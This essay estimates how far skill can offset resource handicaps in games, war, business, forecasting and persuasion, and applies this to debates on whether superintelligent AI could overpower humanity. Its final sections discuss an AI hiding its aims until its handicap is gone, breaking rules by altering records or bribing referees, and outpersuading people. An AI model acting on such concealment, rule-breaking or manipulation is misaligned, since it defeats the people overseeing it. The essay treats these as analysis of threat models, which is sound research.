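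In a tournament, a chip lead directly improves a player's chance of winning, because the match ends when one player has all the chips. Between equal players, each one's chance of winning equals their share of the chips, so starting with half as many as the opponent is equivalent to a rating deficit of about 120 points. Applying the formula to Duersch and colleagues' results implies that a player one standard deviation better than the opponent could start with about 47% of the chips and have an even chance of winning. A player at the 99th percentile could do so with about a third of the chips against one at the 1st percentile.

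The same percentiles are 869 rating points apart in chess, or about 12 skill levels, compared with 122 points and fewer than two levels in poker. On Kaufman's scale for rapid games between players averaging 2000, the chess gap is more than enough to offset a rook handicap. Giving an opponent twice as many chips is also a substantial handicap, but the stronger poker player overcomes it with a gap of less than a sixth as many levels.

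## How much skill decides war, business, forecasting and persuasion

Generals, executives and campaigners rarely get to repeat a contest the way poker and chess players can, and nobody keeps a rating list for them. Estimates of depth in these fields therefore have to rely on rougher evidence: how far the best are from the average, how often the better side wins, and how large a shortage of soldiers, money or time the more skilled side has overcome.

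### War

For battles, there is a formula that links numbers to quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and a Russian, M. Osipov, independently worked out how two armies wear each other down. Suppose armies of size A and B are fighting and every soldier can shoot at any enemy. Each soldier in the first army puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the second puts *b* out of action. Then

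dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. The first army wins if this quantity is positive. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers, which is why the rule is called the square law.

An army of 1,000 facing 3,000 needs soldiers nine times as effective to have an even fight, because the required advantage is the square of the ratio of numbers. At odds of two to one, they must be four times as effective, and *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that this only produces a stalemate, so winning takes more. If the soldiers are equally good, the 3,000 wipe out the 1,000 and lose only 172.

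Numbers count for less when soldiers can't all fight at once. In hand-to-hand combat, the extra men in the larger army have to wait for an opponent. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the linear law for this case, in which aA − bB stays constant. An army outnumbered three to one then needs to be only three times as effective. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to ancient combat and to guns firing at unseen targets, and the square law to direct fire. Real battles mix these types. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* applies the square law to the trench battles of the Somme and Verdun, although artillery firing at unseen targets caused most of the deaths there.

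A skilled commander can also avoid fighting the whole enemy army at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 1,400 equally good ones but fight them in two separate groups of 700. Under the square law, 714 of the 1,000 survive the first fight and 141 survive the second. An army that can divide its enemy into k equal parts and fight them one at a time can match an enemy √k times its size, so matching one three times its size takes nine separate fights.

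Records of real battles fit the square law only loosely. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares daily troop strengths at Kursk in 1943 and Iwo Jima in 1945 with the predictions of the law and of a modified model, which came closer. In historical battles, attackers' losses rise with their numbers, according to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, but the law predicts that they fall. For example, it predicts that 120 attackers facing 60 equally good defenders will lose 16 men, while 180 attackers will lose only 10. The law therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of extra soldiers and the skill needed to overcome it.

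Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, concluded from past battles that even the most talented general in Europe would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his own. He counted only two such victories, both by Frederick the Great in 1757. By Clausewitz's figures, Frederick beat 80,000 Austrians at Leuthen with about 30,000 men. Under the square law, each of Frederick's soldiers would have had to be about seven times as effective as an Austrian soldier. But Frederick had marched his army around to one end of the Austrian line and attacked there, so most of the Austrians were too far away to fight at first.

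Other evidence suggests that numbers matter much less. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that population, economic output and troop numbers predict the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin flip. He attributes most of the difference between winning and losing to how armies use their forces. Since about 1918, successful armies have dispersed, used cover, suppressed enemy fire while moving, and kept defences deep with troops in reserve. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after a huge bombardment. A smaller German force arranged in depth stopped them, and the British lost hundreds of tanks.

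The gap can be very large when one side lacks these methods. In February 1991, at 73 Easting in the Iraqi desert, nine American tanks destroyed about 30 Iraqi tanks in under half an hour without losing one. If all 30 had fought at once, the square law would make the American tanks at least 11 times as effective. But the American tanks also had thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm. Biddle attributes such results to both better equipment and Iraqi mistakes, such as badly built defensive positions, so we can't tell from this battle what skill alone is worth.

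The Spanish conquests in the Americas are among the most famous victories against the odds. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and two years later he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled millions of people. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532, while an Inca army of perhaps 80,000 was camped nearby.

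Cortés and Pizarro both had a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed much of the city's population, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, mostly from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the Inca succession, which had begun when the previous emperor died, possibly of a disease that Europeans had brought. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered then joined the Spaniards.

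The Spaniards also had experience their opponents lacked. Pizarro knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage. Atahualpa had never heard of it, and he came to meet Pizarro with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. Like the ring attack on KataGo, a trick such as this hostage-taking works best the first time. By the time of a revolt four years later, Inca forces had learned to trap Spanish columns in mountain passes, and they destroyed several of them.

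People also remember successful expeditions better than failed ones. The Maya killed about half of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's 110 men when he landed in Yucatán in 1517. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. Both expeditions had weapons and training similar to those of Cortés and Pizarro.

War therefore seems to have a long skill chain between the best armies and the worst, but nobody can count its levels. No two armies fight often enough to establish a win rate, better-trained armies usually have better equipment too, and allies can join partway through a war. States that expect to lose often give in without fighting, so the record of wars leaves out many of the most lopsided contests. Among armies of similar quality, Clausewitz's limit of about two to one is probably a better guide than the conquests.

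### Firms and funds

Thousands of firms compete every year, so one can ask how many would look excellent by chance. Books about great companies usually pick outstanding performers and look for what they have in common. *Where have you gone, Joe DiMaggio?*, an article on research that tests this approach, criticizes such studies for simply asserting what counts as great performance. The researchers instead ranked every company traded on American exchanges from 1966 to 2006, about 220,000 company-years.

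An early version of the study, described in *Lucky or Good?* (2010), examined 865 firms with at least 11 years of data. After adjusting for industry, size and other factors outside management's control, it found 45 that ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If every firm had an independent 10% chance of ranking there each year, only two or three of the 865 would do so five or more times in 11 years.

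But a firm's results carry over from one year to the next. Suppose a firm in the top tenth has a 50% chance of staying there the next year, perhaps because of a patent or a lucky contract, and all firms are otherwise the same. About 36 of the 865 would then reach the top tenth five times in 11 years, with no lasting difference in skill. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how easily 45 great firms could be mostly lucky. Many of the firms also had more than 11 years of data, and so more chances to get lucky.

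Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, use the same idea with finer ranks. In their benchmark, a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year. They find more sustained top performers than this benchmark produces, so some firms seem to have a lasting advantage. But chance produces enough sustained top performers to fool many observers, and telling lucky firms from those with a lasting advantage requires a much longer record than most success studies demand.

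Even a lasting advantage may not come from skill, since a firm can own a scarce resource or benefit from a favourable law. Competitors can also change the game, which chess players can't do. According to its founders, Netflix offered to sell itself to the video rental chain Blockbuster for $50 million in 2000, and Blockbuster refused. Ten years later Blockbuster was bankrupt. Netflix had overcome an enormous deficit in money and customers by making Blockbuster's shops unnecessary, but most small firms that try something similar disappear.

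Skill is easier to measure in investment funds because everyone can buy the same shares. Fama and French's *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010) covered American share funds from 1984 to 2006, about 1,300 on average, and compared each fund's return with that of a passive portfolio with similar characteristics. The average fund matched its benchmark before costs but trailed it by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points a year after costs.

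To separate skill from luck, Fama and French simulated the same funds 10,000 times with every manager's true skill set to zero. The real results were more spread out than the simulated ones. They fit a standard deviation in managers' true ability of about 1.25 percentage points a year before costs, and values much below 0.75 or above 1.75 do not fit the data. On that estimate, fewer than 16% of managers add more than 1.25 points a year, about enough to cover investors' costs.

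By a rough calculation, this makes a short skill chain. Suppose luck moves each fund's yearly result by 5 percentage points either way. A manager in the top 2% would then beat one in the bottom 2% in only about 76% of years, so fewer than three 60% steps would separate them. Comparing their results over ten years would widen the gap to almost nine steps. Deca-chess lengthens the chain in chess in the same way.

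Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, dispute the estimate. They show that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large real gains, while a rival method finds skill even when no fund has any. The true spread of skill could therefore be wider. Either way, fund managers are a selected group. Before costs, one active investor's gain is another's loss, so a manager has to outperform other professionals to look good. The results show how much these managers differ from each other, not from an ordinary person picking shares.

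### Forecasting

Luck also affects forecasters' results, but many forecasters answer the same questions, so their results are easier to compare. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose each event on a list has a 70% chance of happening. Anna forecasts 70% every time, and Ben forecasts 60%. Anna's average score is better by 0.01. She is ahead 65% of the time after ten events and about 84% of the time after a hundred. A short list therefore makes it hard to tell good forecasters apart.

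A few people are consistently better at forecasting than others, and the best in past tournaments are called superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, so their skill made up for a horizon five times as long. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant subjects did equally well on 38 questions that the institute asked in 2022 and could check by mid-2025.

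Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, however skilled the forecaster, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow too quickly. At such a limit, the best possible forecast is how often the event happens on average, which anyone can look up. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics or economics. The skill chain gets shorter as forecasts reach further ahead, and some writers infer that long-term planning has little value. The chain also ends at a different point than in chess, because even a perfect forecaster is often wrong about single events.

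AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026, at least on short questions. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question in the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap is much too small to separate from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so adding more bots made the team worse.

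In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised a combined total of over $15 million. His win may overstate how far skill can make up for a lack of money, because he could rent language models that companies had spent vast sums to train. A rank among all entrants can also overstate a bot's skill. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, but 33rd of only 54 among those who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches.

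Results on ForecastBench, which draws its questions from data series and prediction markets, are similar but more disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

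Good Judgment also asks whether the systems forecast or merely copy the market. An earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In *The copier line*, a forum analysis without outside review, Dominus (2026) tested the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. None reliably beat the market price they received, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters came close but didn't clearly beat it either. If the market is already near the best possible forecast, no one can improve on it much.

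Traders can still profit from a small edge because they can repeat it and reinvest their gains. One developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which takes almost 16 doublings. But this was the sixth-best return in the site's history, a result achieved by the luckiest of the skilled traders.

Most of this evidence covers questions that resolve within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether accuracy on short, well-defined questions carries over to long horizons and vague concepts. Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. Forecasters on a tournament site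 don't affect the outcome, but a government or company that acts on a forecast may change what happens, and its rivals will respond.

### Persuasion

Of the four fields, only persuasion has a large controlled experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

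The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue for, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them two more sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

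| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best 10% from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted opinions by about 14 points in the first two studies, while the highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9. People differ surprisingly little in how persuasive they are. Years of competition, careful selection and coaching together made a difference of five points, little more than the AI's remaining lead over the coached debaters.

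In the fourth study, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%.

The share of a policy's initial opponents who ended up supporting it gives an estimate of the number of skill levels in persuasion. That share was 48% after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. If two persuaders each talked to one opponent of the policy, and the contest counted only when exactly one of them succeeded, the most effective human group would beat the least effective 62% of the time, or slightly more than one level. The AI would beat the most effective human group 64% of the time, or 1.4 levels. The range from the least effective human group to the AI is therefore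 between two and three levels for a single conversation. If each side talks to a hundred opponents of the policy, the AI comes out ahead of the best human group about 98% of the time.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a handicapped version that had to write short messages at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

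The number of checkable factual claims per conversation explained most of the differences between groups. The fast AI made about 37 and the slow one about 12. The number of accurate claims explained less, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. Whether speed is a skill depends partly on how skill is defined. A chess engine's speed counts as part of its strength, but a campaign with enough money could also gain speed by hiring many typists or preparing answers in advance. The experiment prevented such workarounds by turning off copying and pasting and not letting humans type while they waited for a reply.

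Other features of the design may have favoured the AI. Canvassers normally work face to face, and friends or doctors may persuade people whom a stranger can't. The participants were paid to talk, while most voters would close the chat window. Nobody argued the other side, so the results don't show what happens when two campaigns reach the same person. If both used the same AI, their skill would largely cancel out, and the number of people each side could reach would matter more.

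The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three studies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A campaign would have to keep talking to people to get a lasting result, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

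## What game depth is taken to show about the power of AI

People who expect an AI system to overpower humanity and people who doubt it both cite chess engines. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* begins with the ratings of the chess engine Stockfish (3545) and Magnus Carlsen (2839). Under the Elo formula, this gap of 706 points, or ten skill levels, gives Carlsen an expected score of 1.7%. Some writers treat this as a preview of how humanity would fare against a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost every task. The usual reply, as in the article's subtitle, is that "the world isn't a giant chess game."

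The debate tends to merge three questions that can have different answers:

- how many skill levels lie above the best people
- how large a shortage of money, machines or allies each level can make up for
- whether an AI system would have to win from behind at all

The resources that one level of skill can make up for vary by game. Overcoming an opponent's double stack of chips in poker takes far fewer levels than overcoming a missing rook in chess. Even if the real world had hundreds of skill levels above the best people, that alone wouldn't show how much a system with little money could do.

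### An amateur with an extra queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI system to an amateur playing a grandmaster at chess. He saw no point in working out the details of such a fight, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replies that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish. By Miles's reasoning, Stockfish would win those games too. titotal concludes that a large enough shortage of resources defeats any amount of skill, and that people might have a large enough advantage if they discovered a rogue AI system early. A less capable AI system that people control might also beat a more capable one that they don't.

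titotal doesn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would also favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, a system caught early would still depend on people for electricity and servers, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to the server farm.

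The general point is correct in chess, where a player who starts a queen down loses to perfect play. But whether people can use such an advantage depends on how many mistakes they make. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, even though he played without his queen. The argument therefore only works if humanity is more like the adult titotal than the child, and chess can't show whether it is.

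Leela's odds bots have since shown that Stockfish was a poor test of how large a handicap a strong program can give. One later reviewer of titotal's post wrote that Leela had severely undermined its main result. Another agreed that the post was wrong but was fond of it, because people discussing it in the comments had correctly predicted that a bot trained to exploit human mistakes would do much better.

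### A forecast about a missing queen

A forum essay on the limits of superintelligence, written before the first Leela odds bot went online, put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500. Using Kaufman's old figure of 200 points for a pawn, it estimated that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. The Elo formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 99.7% at those ratings.

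The forecast was badly wrong for blitz. Kaufman estimates in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that a player needs a FIDE rating of about 2350 to score more than half against Leela at queen odds, with five minutes a game or three minutes plus two seconds a move. At one minute plus one second a move, the required rating rises to about 2550. At one minute with no increment, Kaufman puts it at Hikaru Nakamura's level, because nobody else had scored even 40%. The Leela Chess Zero project likewise wrote in December 2025 that a person needs to be close to international master strength to break even at queen odds in blitz.

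Grandmasters have lost to Leela at queen odds over long series of games. By a count in the same thread, Nikita Petrov, whose Lichess blitz rating is 2900, scored 25% when Leela had White (21 wins, 15 draws, 79 losses) and 40% when he had White (21 wins, 16 draws, 36 losses). Both scores are lower than expected from a break-even rating of 2350, so many of the games were probably faster than 3+2. Another post there reports a survey of 3+2 games in March and April, which put the break-even point on the Lichess blitz scale at 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. Another member of the thread warns that queen odds is not exactly chess, so some players rated below 2200 may do better than some rated above 2400.

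Nobody has shown anything similar at classical speed. The Jerusalem event included no games at queen odds, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which sorts the bots' Lichess games by time control, often found too few classical games to show anything interesting. Kaufman, who is 78, said in December 2025 that he generally lost to the queen-odds bot at blitz and generally won at rapid. At rook odds, longer thinking time helped people by 490 to 590 rating points. If it helps as much at queen odds, a player rated about 1800 would break even with the bot at classical speed. A grandmaster rated 2500 would then score about 98%, close to what the forum essay predicted.

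The table also applies the essay's method to other handicaps, using textbook values of 3 pawns for a knight and 5 for a rook. For the queen, it gives the essay's own figure of 1500, though valuing the queen at 9 pawns would give 1700.

| Missing piece | Forecast at 200 points a pawn | Leela in blitz | Leela in classical games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2900 | about 3050 | about 2600 |
| Rook | 2500 | about 2900 | about 2400 |
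| Queen | 1500 | about 2350 | about 1800, extrapolated |

The essay's method assumes that each missing pawn's worth of material lowers a player's rating by the same amount, however much is missing and however much time the opponent has. The games contradict both assumptions. Playing without a queen instead of a knight lowers Leela's level by 700 or 800 points, but the method predicts 1400. At classical speed, the method also overestimates Leela's strength without a knight. The comparison is rough, since AlphaZero's 3500 rating comes from games between engines and Leela's levels come from games against people.

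### Long plans in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI systems will surpass people in many fields but doubt that this would let such a system outmanoeuvre humanity. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software, from long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over ten years. Other people can judge a bridge design before it is built, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

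Barak and Edelman argue that better thinking gains less as plans reach further ahead, because the world is chaotic. They expect sophisticated methods to lose their advantage over simple rules in business and politics, as they do in long-range weather forecasting. They also argue that people will have AI tools with short-term goals, so the contest that matters is between an AI system pursuing a long-term plan and people who use such tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have the least advantage in long-term planning.

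Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists 1.0, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 and mayors 0.6. But doctors are also far below the top 0.1%, even though Barak and Edelman count medicine among the fields that demand more cognitive skill. The scores also provide little evidence about what would happen far outside the human range.

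They also argue that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance per step, a learner gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. A company can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as AlphaZero could. This part of the argument is the most dated, because the essay's example of a successful language model is GPT-3, and developers have since had more success with trial-and-error training outside games.

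In terms of game depth, Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if the skill chain for long-term planning ends not far above the best people. Chess can't test this, because they count winning a chess game as a short-term goal. Forecasting is more relevant. The results so far are compatible with their view, since AI systems have caught up with the best forecasters mainly on questions that resolve within months.

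In coin-chess, coin flips reduce the value of both skill and an extra rook, so noise alone doesn't favour the side with more resources. Unpredictability helps that side only if it reduces what a better planner gains from each decision (d in the random-walk model) while the extra resources keep their value.

Even then, small gains can add up without long plans. In the same model, a chess player makes up for a missing knight by gaining a little on each move, without foreseeing the later positions. An AI system could likewise pursue a distant goal through a series of good short-term decisions, revising its plan as events unfold. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI advisers can do the same, so the dispute depends on how much those advisers help.

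Games offer evidence about the human with a short-term AI tool that Barak and Edelman describe. A person who secretly consults an engine during an odds match is such a human, and organisers ban this because it would ruin the contest. When Komodo gave its own previous version a knight, it almost always lost. A defender who never makes human mistakes can protect a much smaller lead than a human can.

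The chess record also suggests that people may not stay useful for long. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and engines could beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero. They presume that the human players would now be superfluous. If the same happened in business or war, people with AI tools would do best to follow the tools' advice, and their safety would depend on whether the tools were trustworthy.

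Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much in manipulating others, and give the example of trying to take a bone from a dog. The persuasion experiments gave the opposite result over a single conversation, though most of the effect had faded months later. One reader of their essay objects that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy, since an AI system needs only one that works. Another points out that science and engineering also need long-term plans. Richard Hamilton, for example, worked out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

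*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, makes the stronger claim that many hard problems have no vastly more efficient solution for a cleverer mind to find. It adds that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a superintelligence. In chess, at least, the asymmetry has to be large. Kaufman says that players below FIDE master level generally can't win a blitz match against Leela even with an extra queen.

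Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes a position between these views. Sotala reviews research on human expertise and asks how far AI could improve on two of its main components, mental simulation and pattern recognition. He accepts the limits on prediction but thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, perhaps mastering fields that are now too hard for people.

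### A game deeper than chess

The opposing argument is that chess understates what skill can do because the world is a far bigger game. Intelligence has almost no scope in noughts and crosses, more in chess, and more still in Go. If this pattern extends to the real world, where the number of possible actions is vast, even a small advantage in intelligence might be decisive. One proponent compares humans in the game of real life to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules.

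The series rests on the premise that headroom grows with the number of possible actions and positions. Comparing noughts and crosses with chess supports this, but comparing chess with Go hardly does. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions and Go about 10^170, yet the best humans seem to be about as many levels from perfect play in Go as in chess. One participant in the debate about titotal's games predicted that a head start would count for less in Go than in chess, because longer games on a bigger board give the better player more chances to catch up. The customary handicaps, measured in skill levels, don't show this. Shogi allows much larger handicaps than chess mainly because players can reuse captured pieces, a rule that has little to do with the number of positions.

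Shogi, in which players can reuse the pieces they capture, may be the better analogy for the argument. In war and business, the weaker side can also use what it wins, such as money, machines or the opponent's allies. Hernán Cortés overcame an enormous deficit largely by recruiting the Aztecs' enemies. If an AI system could use small gains to make larger ones this way, its initial handicap would matter less.

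Proponents also expect the world to contain weaknesses that nobody has found. The ring attack on KataGo offers some support for this. But KataGo couldn't change its own play during those matches, whereas a society can respond to an attack and even change the rules. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. One contributor to the same debate argues that forgers willing to go further might have wrecked the currency. Another replies that the government could have issued a more secure note and used tax and bank records to restore people's money.

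Games also limit the advantage of speed, because an engine must wait for its opponent to move. In the world, a fast AI system might act a thousand times before a person responds. Extra moves are valuable in games, as Go's handicap stones show, but the analogy holds only if thinking is the main thing slowing people down. Many actions take physical time, according to the missing-queen forecast. Designing a fusion power plant would still require experiments, and even a superintelligence would need an energy industry to supply it.

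An AI system could also ignore the rules. To win at queen odds, it might alter the file that records the position or bribe the referee. This is a fair objection to treating a missing queen as the limit of what a superintelligence could overcome. But the rules also protect the engine, since they don't let its opponent cut the power. If both sides could break the rules, the side that was better at it would benefit, and game results don't show which side that would be.

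Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans would be defeated by superintelligent AI. The sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* explains why they think trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent systems would be risky. Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security, replied that the book's thesis remains unproven. It considers three questions open, including whether an AI system with harmful goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle that question conclusively.

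### Returns to more computing

Some writers use chess to argue that AI systems will gain strength more slowly than people fear. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, answers that designing machines may show the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, it grows over time T like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

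How quickly returns diminish in chess depends on the scale. At Regan's 30 rating points per doubling of speed, an engine's rating grows with the logarithm of its computing power. But rating differences are proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning. Sixteen times as much computing power adds 120 points, which doubles the ratio of the engine's expected points to its opponent's. That ratio therefore grows with the fourth root of computing power, which is still slow but much faster than a logarithm.

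A change that makes a system stronger at ordinary chess can also have a different effect on the handicap it can overcome. Thinking longer made Leela worse at queen odds until its developers changed how it modelled its opponent. Rating curves for ordinary chess are therefore weak evidence of how much a system could achieve with fewer resources, even if they were a good guide to machine design.

### Whether the AI system starts from behind

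Several readers of titotal's post reject the comparison with a handicap game. One argues that a malevolent AI system would not announce itself when it was weakest, so detecting its deceit would already be a contest of intelligence. Another says that absorbing most of the world's information would itself be a large resource. In this view, the system would cooperate, make alliances and gather resources until it no longer needed to win from a disadvantage.

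This argument assumes that an AI system could be much better than people at earning money, gaining trust and hiding its aims. It does not depend on how large a handicap skill can overcome in an open fight. Handicap games offer little evidence about the assumption, because both players know they are opponents and neither can persuade the other to give up a piece. The persuasion and forecasting studies provide more direct evidence, though they did not test whether a system could conceal a plan for years.

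The strongest part of titotal's reply is the condition that people catch the system early. Until they do, its gains may be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial success, and its owners may willingly give it more computing power and access. The relevant handicap is the one the system still has when people realise there is a conflict, and it could be far smaller than the one it started with.

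If no handicap remained, the number of skill levels between the two sides would matter more, and the resources each level is worth would matter much less. Even a one-level lead would be nearly decisive in a long enough contest, since the stronger side would win a best-of-101 series with no draws about 98% of the time.
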